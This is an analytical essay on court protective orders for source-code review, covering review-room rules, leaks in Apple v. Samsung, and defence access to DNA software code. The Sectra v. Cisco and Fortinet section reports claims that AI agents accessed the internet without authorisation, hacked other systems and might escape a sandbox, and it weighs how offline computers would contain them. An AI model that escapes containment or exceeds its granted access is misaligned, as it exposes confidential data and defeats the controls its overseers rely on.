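Courts differ widely on how much of a reviewer's work can leave the room. K&L Gates reports that in EPL v. Apple, a 2013 patent case, the Northern District of California required EPL's reviewers to examine code and take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. The court also banned mobile phones, and Apple promised to provide a landline.

A Texas dispute shows how a court can protect such notes. MasterObjects had accused at least two sets of Facebook products or features of infringing four patents. Both sides accepted that MasterObjects' reviewers could type notes but not copy code into them. Facebook wanted to cap the notes at 100 pages, which MasterObjects called inadequate. Williams (2020) reported in *Judge Albright Rules on Disputed Source Code Protocol* that the judge set a baseline of 200 pages. He also limited printed code to 250 pages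 in total and 25 consecutive pages, and allowed these limits to be extended if necessary.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Protective Order* (2020) required Facebook to give reviewers a second offline computer just for notes. At the end of each day, the reviewers saved their notes to an encrypted drive and took it with them, and Facebook had to delete its copy without reading it. Facebook could not record their keystrokes or monitor what they viewed on screen. Reviewers could name files, functions and variables in their notes, and their side could quote up to 50 consecutive lines of code in a court filing or an expert report. The order let mock jurors see attorneys'-eyes-only material if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but it expressly barred them from seeing source code.

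Courts do not always accept page limits like these. In a 2014 case in Los Angeles, Apple proposed that the court presume any printout over 30 pages excessive and cap the total at 250 pages or 10 percent of the code, whichever was greater. According to K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014), the court rejected both numbers as arbitrary and kept the usual "reasonably necessary" standard. Apple's cap was at least as generous as the one Facebook later obtained. A fixed number does, however, save the parties from arguing over every request.

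The same judge, Alan Albright, was stricter about notes in *VideoShare, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. By VideoShare's account, its expert, Nabil Sarhan, had five days with more than 2.6 million files of Meta's code. He identified about 600 as evidence of infringement but could print only 325 pages. He therefore saved a list of file names and locations, containing no code, on the review computer so that VideoShare's lawyers could choose what to print.

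Meta refused to hand it over, because the protective order prohibited electronic notes on that machine. Albright agreed that Sarhan had broken the order. He let VideoShare return once to copy the list by hand or request printouts, after which Meta could destroy it.

File names can reveal something about how a company organises its product, and the Facebook order gave AEO protection to documents that contained them. But that order also let reviewers type the names into their notes and take the notes away. Copying 600 file locations by hand is slow and error-prone, and VideoShare's lawyers would end up with the same information. The ruling enforced the order as written, and a lawyer might have avoided the dispute by asking for a note-taking computer during the negotiations.

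### The examiners' complaints and the companies' reply

People who examine code for a living have complained about such terms for years. Loren and Johnson Laird (2013), in *Computer Software-Related Litigation*, criticized what they called "the overly-protective order", including rules that allow only handwritten notes, forbid experts to study printed code outside the review room, and require a proctor to watch them. The maker of the DNA software in State v. Pickett offered a criminal defendant's experts similarly restrictive terms.

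Schulman's *Source Code Protective Orders, from the perspective of a source-code examiner* (2019) draws on about 20 years of this work to describe the problems these orders cause. In a copyright case, an expert has to compare two programs, yet lawyers sometimes agree to keep them on separate standalone computers in different cities and forbid copying between them. The expert can then do little more than compare handwritten notes. Schulman blames some of this on lawyers who adopt a model order designed for patent cases, where an expert compares code with the words of a patent and doesn't need a second program.

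Working offline creates smaller obstacles. An expert who finds an unusually long function name may want to check online whether it comes from a public standard or from open-source software that anyone may copy. She has to write the name on paper, walk to another room and type it in. Schulman concedes that searching for even a snippet of code can leak confidential information, and that preventing this is a legitimate reason to disconnect the computer.

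Print requests reveal the expert's thinking to the other side, so she also has a reason to put them off until the last moment, when she has less time to correct a mistake. The lawyers who imposed the restrictions can later use those restrictions against her. Schulman imagines a lawyer asking an expert to admit that she had only a limited view of the code, while the producing party's expert saw everything. If she is reluctant to complain about the rules, jurors may discount her findings without learning who limited her access.

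Schulman's legal objection is that courts normally require a party seeking secrecy to show specific harm, but seldom do so for source code. A large program may consist mostly of open-source software, and anyone who owns a product can sometimes reconstruct much of its code. In *Source Code & Software Patents*, an outline for a book, he adds that labelling all of the code secret leads people to overlook the particular trade secrets within it. Much of this could be avoided by having reviewers pick out the files they need and then deciding which of those deserve strict protection, but Schulman notes that the parties seldom do this.

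He also suspects that some companies want the inconvenience for its own sake, and says that their law firms sometimes relax the rules when the client is away. Zeidman (2026), an expert witness, goes further in *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis*, where he argues that parties with poor arguments in software copyright and trade-secret cases exploit technologically outdated orders. He considers the model order antiquated and thinks that disconnected computers make the outcome of a case more arbitrary and probably unfair. These are the impressions of people whose work the rules make harder. A company with a strong defence and a valuable secret would ask for the same restrictions, so the request is poor evidence of a weak case.

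Companies reply that they cannot undo a leak. Meta called its source code its "crown jewel" in the VideoShare dispute and warned that an unauthorised release could be disastrous. It also said it had installed every tool VideoShare requested, and that the 600 relevant files Sarhan found disproved his complaints about the computer. Those files are only a partial answer, since nobody knows what he would have found with better tools or more time.

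The companies could add that strict conditions help their opponents get access at all. Micron, the American memory-chip maker, resisted giving 73 printed pages of code to lawyers for Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese state-owned rival, because it feared theft. The Federal Circuit declined to reverse the order to produce them, according to *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation* (Royka and Zuziak, 2025). The court considered Micron's fear mere suspicion and the existing protective order sufficient. If that protective order had been looser, the judges might have found the fear harder to dismiss.

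Schulman proposes testing whether a restriction is really about secrecy by applying it to the producing party's own outside experts as well. These experts could also leak the code, although the company chose them and has more reason to trust them. If the company lets them work at home with a full copy, it should be able to explain why the other side's experts need a locked room.

### AI tools in Sectra v. Cisco and Fortinet

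In March 2026 Sectra Communications, a Swedish cybersecurity company, sued the network-equipment makers Cisco and Fortinet in Texas, alleging that they had infringed a patent on technology that helps mobile devices switch between Wi-Fi and cellular networks. The protective order allowed Sectra to review their code with licensed software, subject to the producing party's approval.

Sectra asked to use Qwen, Ollama and Cline. Qwen is a family of AI models from the Chinese company Alibaba, many of which anyone can download. Ollama runs such models on a user's own computer, and Cline is a coding agent that lets a model open files and run commands. Together they would let an AI model search the code on the review computer without sending anything to an outside service. By October the two sides had told the judge they were "diametrically opposed", according to Davis (2026), in *Cisco, Fortinet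 Fear Security Risk Of AI Use In Patent Case*.

The defendants argued that AI tools posed "both known and unknowable risks" and that a leak would cause irreparable damage. They pointed to recent reports of AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had accessed the internet without authorisation and hacked other systems. They argued that an agent in the review room might also "escape the sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it. Sectra replied that this was impossible because the computers would not be connected to the internet. It accused the defendants of a "generalized fear of AI" and said the order required them to have a reasonable basis for withholding approval.

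On 4 December 2026 District Judge Robert Schroeder ruled for the defendants. Law360 (2026) reported that he found Sectra wanted the tools largely for "convenience and cost-savings", and that this did not outweigh the defendants' "serious and legitimate inadvertent disclosure concerns". He saw a "cognizable risk" that the tools would break out of the sandbox, so he considered the defendants' objections "not unreasonable".

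Sectra's argument about the offline computers is stronger than this outcome suggests. An agent needs a connection to reach the internet, and a computer with no network cable and no wireless hardware has none, however capable the agent is. If someone has only switched off the wireless connection in the settings, an agent that can run commands might switch it back on, but a technician can prevent that by removing the wireless card. In the passages that Law360 quotes, Schroeder accepts the risk of escape without explaining how code would leave a machine that had no connection.

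Code could also leave the room in other ways, and these give the defendants a better argument than the one about rogue agents. A model can quickly write a detailed description of a large program, which a reviewer could then carry out in her notes. A competent engineer might rebuild much of the program from a good enough description, which would weaken the limits on printing. Someone also has to bring the AI software in on a drive. As with any software a reviewer brings in, this could introduce malicious code, and the danger would return if the producing party later reconnected the computer to its own network. A court could respond by capping and inspecting the AI's output and having the computer wiped at the end of the case.

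Schroeder's description of the benefit as convenience and cost savings is also open to question. If an engineer can properly read only 100 lines a day, cost determines how much of the code anyone examines. Producing parties can usually analyse their own code however they like. The Facebook order, for instance, placed no limits on a party's use of its own material. Cisco and Fortinet may therefore be able to prepare their defence with tools that Sectra cannot use. But experts have reviewed code for decades without AI models, and Sectra can still search the code with conventional software.

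The protective order gave the defendants the right to approve software, so the court decided only whether they had refused unreasonably. It did not find that AI tools are unsafe for reviewing source code. In Johnson v. Ford, Eifert was writing the terms herself, and she weighed the value of different kinds of tool and rejected most of Ford's objections. A party that expects to want AI tools would do better to name them and their safeguards before it signs the order.

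### AI tools and less sensitive evidence

In other American cases of 2026, judges allowed parties to use some AI tools on confidential documents.

| Case | Material covered | AI tools allowed | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffries v. Harcros, Kansas, March | Everything produced in discovery, confidential or not | "Closed" tools, which do not train on what users submit | The judge granted the defendants' request over the plaintiffs' objections |
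| Morgan v. V2X, Colorado, March | Confidential information | Tools whose provider is bound by contract not to train on the material, to limit its disclosure and to delete it on request | The judge rejected both sides' drafts and wrote her own |
| Air-Evac v. Aetna, Connecticut, November | Material that a party has labelled confidential | Secure document-review platforms open only to lawyers on the case, and business tools that do not train on, keep or disclose the data | The parties agreed |
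| Sectra v. Cisco and Fortinet, Texas, December | Source code | None of those requested | The judge upheld the defendants' objections |

The first three orders deal with what an AI provider does with the documents it receives. In *Jeffries*, people living near a Kansas City chemical plant sued over chronic injuries they blamed on its emissions. According to Smith's *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Bar on Open-Loop AI Tools* (2026), the judge reasoned that nobody can practically retrieve or delete a document once a public AI tool has trained on it. A protective order normally depends on a party's ability to do both. National Law Review's *Consider Secure or Closed AI Systems* (2026) lists further dangers, including loss of legal privilege and breaches of data-protection law.

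The residents objected that the restriction would raise their costs and limit their right to share documents that were not confidential. The judge answered that they could still publish these documents on a website or in a court filing. Oddly, a resident may therefore post a document online but may not ask a public chatbot to summarise it, even though a company that trains AI models on web pages could then collect the document anyway. The judge's reasoning is more persuasive for confidential papers, or for privileged ones that a party has handed over by mistake.

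Sectra's tools would have run on an offline computer and sent nothing to a provider, so they carried less risk of a provider keeping or reusing the data than the tools these orders allow. Schroeder refused them because of what the AI might do by itself, a risk that no contract with a provider can remove. Two weeks before his ruling, *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, recommended the Air-Evac order as a useful model for negotiations. The same firm represented Cisco and Fortinet. Its positions are compatible, because Air-Evac did not concern source code, but they suggest that even lawyers who are comfortable with AI tools treat code as a special case.

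AI tools also create a new record of what a reviewer looked for. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the Conservation Law Foundation, which was suing Shell, to hand over the prompts its expert had used to filter Shell's documents. Dechert, another law firm, believes this was the first federal ruling of its kind. The expert had used OpenAI's GPT-4o through a private server, which kept the documents secure but did not protect her method from disclosure. The Air-Evac parties agreed to protect prompts and logs as confidential legal work, except where an expert must disclose them or a judge finds good cause.

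Morgan, the plaintiff in the Colorado case, had no lawyer and used AI to help him prepare. V2X, the company he was suing, wanted anyone using an AI tool to check its provider's security first. Morgan proposed allowing any "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose provider did not train on the documents. According to National Law Review's *Should Protective Orders Expressly Restrict Using AI with Confidential Information?* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her own wording would rule out most, if not all, mainstream free or cheap tools for confidential material. Large firms can buy services that qualify, and she called the gap between them and people like Morgan a "growing problem". Morgan could still use any tool for work that did not involve uploading confidential information. She warned both sides against labelling too much as confidential, because each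 label now also limited his access to affordable help with that document.

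## The leak of licence terms in Apple v. Samsung

Review-room rules control what an expert can carry out, but her report has to include some of what she learned, and lawyers often send edited copies of such reports to their clients. In Apple v. Samsung, a patent suit over smartphones, one expert report exposed attorneys'-eyes-only material to more than 200 people whom the protective order did not allow to see it.

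### How one missed redaction spread

Samsung's damages expert, David Teece, analysed the terms of Apple's confidential patent licences with Nokia, Ericsson and other companies in his report. Samsung's outside law firm, Quinn Emanuel, could read the whole report but had to black out those terms before Samsung's own staff saw it. In his *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014), Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed how the terms leaked.

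Late one night in March 2012, a junior associate at the firm left some of the licence terms in the report unredacted. On 24 March the firm put the report on a file-transfer site and emailed more than 90 Samsung employees instructions for downloading it. The site came down within ten days, but by then employees had downloaded the report and passed it around.

In December a senior associate emailed the same version to Daniel Shim, an in-house lawyer at Samsung who wanted it for another case. The junior associate checked his old redactions, found the gap, and told the senior associate and a partner about it and that Apple had never approved the redactions. The senior associate asked Shim to delete the email, and Shim said he had. Nobody at the firm traced the copies sent out nine months earlier, or told Apple or Nokia. Two weeks later the firm sent Shim a corrected copy, with an email chain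 that showed exactly where to find the secret passages in the old one. The corrected copy still revealed some of Ericsson's terms. In May 2013 Shim sent the firm a copy with the terms still exposed, and the firm again did nothing.

Apple and Nokia might never have learned of the leak if a Samsung executive had not brought up the licence terms in a negotiation. On 4 June 2013, Samsung and Nokia were discussing a licence. According to Paul Melin of Nokia, the Samsung executive Seungho Ahn recited the terms of Apple's licence with Nokia, said he had got them from his lawyers, and added that "all information leaks". Ahn later said that he had estimated the figure from public information and only pretended to be certain. Nokia went to court on 1 July. Quinn Emanuel confirmed the disclosure to Nokia on 16 July and told Apple's outside lawyers on 1 August, more than seven months after its own associate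 had noticed the mistake.

### What the court could prove

Samsung and Nokia first tried to settle the matter between themselves. In August 2013 they signed an agreement, recorded in the *Stipulation and Proposed Order re Motion for Protective Order by Nokia Corporation* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Under the agreement, an outside forensic firm would search the files of the Samsung employees who had received the terms and log every document that mentioned or used them. Samsung's lawyers could redact privileged entries before Nokia saw the log.

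Grewal approved the agreement in October but also ordered Samsung to produce documents and witnesses, because he doubted that Samsung and its lawyers would investigate themselves properly without court supervision. He then knew of at least 50 employees who could have opened the file-transfer site, according to Fortune (2013). The figure of more than 200 recipients came from the investigation he ordered.

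Samsung then claimed attorney-client privilege over so many documents that Apple and Nokia could not work out what had happened. Grewal read the documents, more than 20,000 pages, in private. Samsung was relying on them to argue that the leaks were accidental and that nobody had used the terms, but Apple and Nokia could not read them. Grewal eventually ruled that Samsung had given up its privilege by using the documents this way, and ordered it to give 92 of them to Nokia and seven to Apple. District Judge Koh upheld that ruling in *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2015). She added that a party would not always lose its privilege because of a breach, but that these breaches were "egregious and not properly remedied".

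Samsung also argued that an accident could not violate an order against "voluntarily" distributing protected material. Grewal took the word to mean "without a court compelling it", so any unauthorised disclosure violated the order, whatever the intent. But he imposed no sanction for the missed redaction itself, because such mistakes are inevitable in a case this large.

Grewal did sanction Samsung and its law firm for letting the mistake spread. John Quinn, the firm's founder, had told him that the firm was "650 lawyers wide and 1 lawyer deep", and no second lawyer had checked the redactions before the report went to a competitor. Samsung routinely circulated litigation documents to employees around the world, including hundreds with no part in the Apple case. Grewal called Samsung's failure to set up safeguards wilful. He also sanctioned the firm for its silence in December 2012 and July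 2013.

Apple and Nokia's most serious accusation was that Samsung had used the terms in its negotiations with Nokia and Ericsson. Samsung answered that Ericsson had disclosed its own terms during a mediation, and a lawyer from another firm swore to this. Samsung said the Nokia figure came from news reports, Ahn's guesswork and a memo that outside lawyers had compiled from public filings. Grewal found each explanation about Nokia weak, but together they left him unpersuaded that Samsung had used the report in either negotiation.

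Grewal did not believe Shim, who denied having used the report. In June 2012 Shim had sent a colleague the terms of the Nokia licence. He testified that he could not remember why, then swore six days later that he had worked out the terms from a spreadsheet he was allowed to see. The spreadsheet did not name the companies, but only one licence was in euros, and Shim said he had inferred that it was Nokia's. Even if Grewal was right to doubt this story, it shows how a single detail can identify a company whose name has been removed.

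The finding on use therefore does little to clear Samsung. Emails and download records can prove that a document reached the wrong people, but to prove use, Apple and Nokia had to show where a negotiator got a number. More than 50 hours of testimony did not settle that.

### The price of the breach

Apple and Nokia proposed penalties that included a ten-year ban on Quinn Emanuel representing anyone against Nokia. Grewal called most of their suggestions "ludicrously overbroad". He ordered the firm to reimburse the two companies for what they had spent on the sanctions dispute, and to ensure that all copies containing the secret terms were permanently deleted within 14 days. For the rest of the two Apple cases, each side also had to get the other's approval for its redactions before distributing or filing a document.

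*Order Setting Reasonable Attorney's Fees and Costs* (Grewal, 2014) required Samsung and its lawyers to pay $1,145,027.95 to Nokia and $893,825.77 to Apple. The total of about $2 million covered the cost of exposing the breach and included no fine or compensation for commercial harm. That is a small sum for Samsung, so much of the deterrent came from the public findings of wrongdoing, which probably hurt a law firm more than a manufacturer.

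### Means of enforcement

Grewal wrote in 2013 that "confidential information remains confidential because counsel and clients alike follow court orders" (quoted in Fortune, 2014). Courts can enforce protective orders in several ways, but some of these do not work on everyone who might see a secret.

| Means | Whom it affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report a leak and retrieve copies | The party that leaked | It depends on that party reporting itself |
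| Paying the other side's legal costs | Parties and their lawyers | It need not cover commercial harm |
| Excluding evidence, striking out a defence or dismissing a claim | Parties | Judges keep the harshest versions for bad faith or wilful misconduct |
| Contempt of court, which can mean a fine or jail | Anyone the order binds, including a lay person who has signed an undertaking | Someone must first discover and prove the breach |
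| Professional discipline | Lawyers and members of some other professions | It cannot touch a person with no professional standing to lose |
| A ban on appearing before a court or agency | Lawyers, and experts who appear regularly | It means nothing to someone who will never appear again |

The Northern District of California's model order requires a receiving party that learns of a leak to notify the owner immediately and do its best to retrieve every copy. It must also tell the unauthorised recipients what the order says and ask them to sign the undertaking. A party that reports a leak supplies evidence against itself, but Grewal's decision to excuse the accidental disclosure and punish only the failure to report it gives law firms a good reason to report early.

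Grewal acted under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers disobedience of discovery orders. The appeals court for the western states applies that rule to violations of protective orders. The appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama has held that the rule does not cover them, so judges there have to rely on other powers.

Professional penalties can be much heavier than the one in this case. The U.S. International Trade Commission, a federal agency that hears import disputes, issues its own protective orders. In import-duty cases, it can bar a person who breaches one, along with their partners and employer, from practising before it for up to seven years. It can also refer the matter to a federal prosecutor or a professional ethics panel. But the Commission's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024) explains that a person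 who never signed an order cannot be found in breach of it. The Commission has taken action against some non-signatories, but only those who appeared before it regularly and knew the rules. An ordinary citizen who had not signed would belong to neither group, while one who had signed would mainly risk being held in contempt.

Even a signed confidentiality promise can be hard to enforce against a paid expert. The economist J. Gregory Sidak signed one when he testified for Qualcomm against Apple at the Commission. After the case ended, he filed freedom-of-information requests for parts of sealed hearing transcripts allegedly mislabelled as confidential. The Commission began a sanctions proceeding against him, but a federal court halted it, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler.

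### How often protective orders fail

There appears to be no count of protective-order breaches across the federal courts. The U.S. International Trade Commission comes closest, because it has published summaries of its own breach investigations since 1991. The summary for 2013 covers four proceedings, the one for 2014 covers five (U.S. International Trade Commission, 2016), and the one for the 2024 fiscal year describes four cases. These numbers are low, but they don't give a breach rate, because the summaries don't compare them with the number of people who had access to secrets or the number of documents they handled.

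All four of the 2024 cases were accidents in which people showed outsiders a document or slide they had prepared. In one, two law firms filed a public brief with confidential information in a footnote. One of the firms then filed a corrected version that hid the information on the page but left it retrievable from the electronic file, and that version stayed online for six days. In another, a consultant showed a slide containing confidential prices at two meetings, and nobody pointed out the problem. The consultant's firm then showed the slide on a large screen at a public hearing, where a Commission employee noticed it. The Commission responded to the four cases with private reprimands and warning letters, and it keeps its investigation records confidential.

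Colleagues, opponents and officials caught these mistakes because they could see the documents. A reviewer who describes a secret to a friend over dinner leaves no document for them to find. A firm that discovers its own mistake may stay silent, as Quinn Emanuel did, and two companies may settle a breach privately. Even a public leak can go unnoticed for months. In October 2013, while the parties were fighting over the Teece report, Apple itself filed a document on the public court docket without blacking out the terms of its Nokia licence, and the error emerged only the following February. Grewal considered it irrelevant to the sanctions, but it suggests that more breaches occur than are known.

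The source-code tier is even harder to judge. The secrets in Apple v. Samsung were licence terms, and the Commission does not describe any of its four 2024 cases as involving code. These cases are weak evidence that review rooms are secure, because an engineer who reuses an idea from a rival's program can write it in new code, and the rival could not notice without access to that code.

### Accidents, deliberate leaks and memory

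The Teece leak began as an accident, and the best protection against accidents is to have more people check each document and to limit who receives it. Grewal's requirement that the other side approve redactions gave the check to the company with the most to lose. Offline computers and limits on printing also help, since they prevent one slip from releasing a whole program. But an expert report that quotes code can leak in the same way as one that quotes licence terms. A note in the model order suggests that a court may require the receiving party to warn the producing party before putting code in a report or filing. Another suggests that in-house lawyers might sometimes see expert reports containing code, which would increase the number of people who could leak it.

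A second proofreader will not stop someone who means to leak. Locked rooms and bans on recording devices make copying harder, and access logs narrow the list of suspects. The threat of contempt or a ruined career deters only those who expect to be caught.

A reviewer may also remember a secret after the review, even if she has no wish to reveal it. Quinn Emanuel could delete copies of the Teece report, but it could not make 200 people forget what they had read. In its agreement with Nokia, Samsung promised not to use Nokia's confidential information in any legal or business matter, except for one defence in the Apple case. Nokia would have struggled to check whether Samsung's negotiators kept that promise.

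Because people remember the secrets they see, courts rely mainly on keeping secrets from people like Ahn, whose job was to negotiate licences, and on limiting what those who do get access may do afterwards. Besides the bar on patent work, the model order suggests that a court may restrict an expert's other work until the case ends if that work could foreseeably lead to misuse.

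## Access to DNA software in State v. Pickett

Disputes over secret code also arise in criminal cases, where the person seeking access may go to prison. Corey Pickett, charged with murder in New Jersey, asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked his DNA to a revolver. The program's owner, the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, was not a party to the case, but its co-founder Mark Perlin was the prosecution's expert witness.

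### How the program linked Pickett to a gun

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased and arrested Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and found two handguns and a ski mask along the routes the men had taken. Conventional DNA analysis showed that Pickett was the main contributor to two samples from the mask. The samples from the guns and another from the mask did not meet the criteria for that method, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the mask and on one of the guns, a Smith & Wesson revolver. It did not link Ferrara to any of the samples.

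Conventional analysis measures the length of a person's DNA at a set of locations, where each person has at most two variants. In a mixture the variants of several people overlap. If the sample is also very small, some variants may go undetected, and stray DNA may add others. TrueAllele uses a statistical model to work out which combinations of people's DNA could have produced the measurements. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

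LR = (probability of the measurements if Pickett contributed) ÷ (probability of the measurements if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the measurements are 1,000 times more probable if Pickett contributed than if an unrelated person did. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, so the ratio alone does not make them 1,000 to 1. The two are easy to confuse, and in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division described the ratio as comparing the probability that one person contributed with the probability that another did.

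No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so before a jury could hear Perlin's results, the trial judge had to hold a *Frye* hearing on whether the software's method was generally accepted in its scientific field. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, the tools needed to run it, and records of how Cybergenetics had developed and tested it. Cybergenetics had published its mathematical method, but nobody outside the company had checked whether the code implemented it correctly.

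### The terms Cybergenetics offered

Cybergenetics would let a defence expert inspect the code only under a confidentiality agreement that was in some ways stricter than the orders in the civil cases. The company would choose the time and place. One of its representatives would supervise the expert, and a camera would record the whole visit. The expert would read the code on a standalone computer that accepted no storage devices, take notes only by hand, and give those notes to Cybergenetics afterwards. Any breach, even a negligent one, would automatically cost $1 million, and the defence would have to carry $3 million of liability insurance.

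The agreement also excluded anyone with a direct or indirect "commercial, research or employment interest" in competing software. The research restriction could have disqualified many of the academics who understood such programs. Pickett's draft order left it out but still barred experts with a commercial or employment interest.

Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, said he could not do the job on these terms. With only handwritten notes, he could not properly document his inspection or collect examples to show the court. He could not compile or run the program, which he considered essential to a rigorous review. A ban on email would stop him from consulting specialists in biology and statistics, fields the code combined with software engineering. He also doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability for a breach.

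Perlin said the program had about 170,000 lines of MATLAB, a language for numerical work. He estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish. The drivers' expert in Johnson v. Ford gave a similar pace of 100 lines a day. Perlin thought Pickett did not need the code, but his estimate was also strong evidence that nobody could review it with only a screen and handwritten notes.

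Pickett's lawyers proposed that their expert use a standalone computer supplied by Cybergenetics, with whatever software he needed, and copy short passages or screenshots into his report. They would file everything under seal, and anyone who wilfully broke the order would face civil and criminal penalties. Cybergenetics and the prosecutors dropped several demands, including their demand for the expert's notes, and offered to hold the inspection at the prosecutor's office, but they kept the supervision, the handwriting rule and the $1 million liability. In June 2020 the trial judge denied Pickett's request, noting that the prosecution was already willing to let his expert view the code and take notes.

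### The four-factor test and the remand

The Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," Judge Fasciale wrote for the three-judge panel. When prosecutors rely on new software of this type, a defendant may see its code and development records under a protective order if he first shows a "particularized need" for them. The trial judge must consider four factors:

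1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering the material, including how far expert testimony supports the request
2. how specific the request is
3. what means, such as a protective order, are available to protect the company's intellectual property
4. any other relevant facts particular to the case

Pickett met the test largely because Adams had written a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed and why. In an earlier New Jersey case, the same court had set aside an order to disclose the algorithms behind a ballistics scanner because the defendant had offered nothing concrete to support the request. A defendant without a capable expert may therefore be unable to get the material that an expert would examine.

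The panel left the trial judge to write the order but commented on the two main disagreements. It had found no case that imposed automatic damages like those Cybergenetics wanted. The Northern District of California's model order had no such clause, even though that court handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes. The judges thought the threat of contempt and professional discipline could protect the code. They also doubted that handwritten notes were practical, quoting Loren and Johnson-Laird's complaint that programmers never meant modern code to be written out by hand.

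The state's Attorney General, who opposed the request, had conceded at the hearing that disclosure would not harm the prosecution. Fasciale added that prosecutors might need the same access if a defendant used TrueAllele to argue for his innocence.

The panel ordered the trial judge to compel production of the code and then finish the *Frye* hearing. Within two weeks, the county prosecutor asked the panel to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). There appears to be no public record of whether a review took place or what it found. Cybergenetics' list of court decisions, *TrueAllele® Admissibility*, extends to October 2026 and includes none from New Jersey. The company has reason to list a favourable ruling, so the trial judge probably never issued one.

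Within weeks, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) quoted the decision in refusing to quash the part of a subpoena that sought TrueAllele's code in a Pittsburgh prosecution. The court told the two sides to propose a protective order covering how and where the defence would see the material.

### What reviewers found in comparable software

The panel justified its decision partly by what happened when courts opened three other forensic programs to review. Those cases support code review to very different degrees.

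New Jersey's precedent was *State v. Chun* (2008), in which the state's Supreme Court ordered the manufacturer Draeger to disclose the code of its Alcotest 7110 breath tester for independent review. Outside analysts found significant errors. According to a defence lawyers' association that filed a brief in Pickett's case, two of these affected how prosecutors had used the results. The court still allowed prosecutors to use the machine on certain conditions, so the main benefit of the review was to identify correctable faults.

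Two computer scientists supporting Pickett, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the court that analysts had found thousands of faults in breath-test software and that judges in New Jersey and Massachusetts had thrown out more than 30,000 tests in a year. But the New Jersey litigation over discarded tests concerned how technicians calibrated the machines, so reading the source code would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

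New York's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) is much better evidence for the value of code review. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the program to analyse DNA mixtures, and prosecutors used its results in thousands of cases. The office fought to keep the code secret until a federal judge refused to quash a defence subpoena. Adams then reviewed the code under a protective order and found that the program did not follow the method described in its validation studies. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica obtained an order releasing the code to the public.

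Reviewers traced one problem to a rule that made FST drop a location on the DNA from its calculation, without telling the user, if the variants detected there together made up more than 97 percent of those in a population. The published studies did not mention the rule, and the developers may have added it after a validation study. Pickett's supporters said it tended to overstate the evidence against a suspect. The panel accepted this but did not say how many results the rule had changed or by how much.

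The medical examiner's office announced that it would phase out FST, but prosecutors had already used the program to convict defendants. In *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (2022), the Appellate Division held that prosecutors had not clearly established general acceptance of FST or of the office's method for testing very small samples. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the court also found that using this evidence at Rochat's trial was not harmless error.

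The panel had weaker support for its claims about STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, which government scientists in New Zealand and South Australia developed. Early in its opinion, the panel wrote that analysts discovered coding errors after a court forced the developers to reveal their code in 2015. It later wrote that an error in Queensland, Australia, had produced false results in 60 cases. But it also cited, in a footnote, a newspaper report that the original and corrected statements appeared to give the same likelihood ratios. The panel eventually conceded that testing had exposed the errors before anyone inspected the code.

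The developers disputed the account within two weeks of the decision. According to STRmix (2021), laboratory analysts found the Queensland error while using the program, and the authorities reissued 24 statements with minor changes. The developer was defending its own product, but its reply is consistent with the panel's concession about testing. Adams had separately reviewed STRmix's code in 2015 and said he identified potential problems that he could not have learned about otherwise. Even so, the Queensland case mainly shows that users can catch an error through careful testing, though the error had been in the program for almost three years.

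### A review that did not get far

A later New Jersey murder case shows how little access may achieve in practice. Paul Caneiro's lawyers wanted to exclude DNA results that two laboratories had produced with STRmix, and the court gave their experts access to the software's code under a protective order. Adams had three days in November 2022 to examine one of the two versions at issue. He expected a program he could run while reading the code, but he could not get the code to build. The developers sent him more documents on the first afternoon, but he still lacked a licence file. Without a working copy, he could not confirm that the code he was reading had produced the results in the case.

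In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Judge Lemieux (2025) blamed Adams for this. Adams said he had reported his difficulties to the developers' local lawyers, but Lemieux found that he had not asked for the help he needed and had not told the court. John Buckleton, a developer and witness, learned of the problem only from Adams's report, dated eight months later. Another defence expert, Paul Martin, also had trouble with the version he reviewed, but he contacted the developers, who solved it.

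Lemieux held twelve days of hearings and ruled that STRmix was reliable. He gave Adams's opinions minimal weight because Adams could identify departures from good software engineering but no specific defect in the code that made STRmix unreliable. Adams acknowledged that STRmix came closer to his engineering standard than any competing program, though he refused to give "partial credit". Heimdahl also testified, and cross-examination showed that his earlier statements about breath tests and recalculated DNA results were inaccurate.

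Lemieux's criticism of the abandoned review seems fair, but three days is a short time to examine a complex program, and the producing party could reasonably have supplied a working copy on the first morning. Adams also suggested that he had seen serious flaws in STRmix during earlier reviews, but said that confidentiality agreements and protective orders prevented him from describing them. Continuing the review would not have lifted those restrictions, and Lemieux held the lack of detail against him. The orders that gave Adams access in earlier cases may have kept a later judge from learning about real flaws, or they may have let Adams cast doubt on the program without having to prove it.

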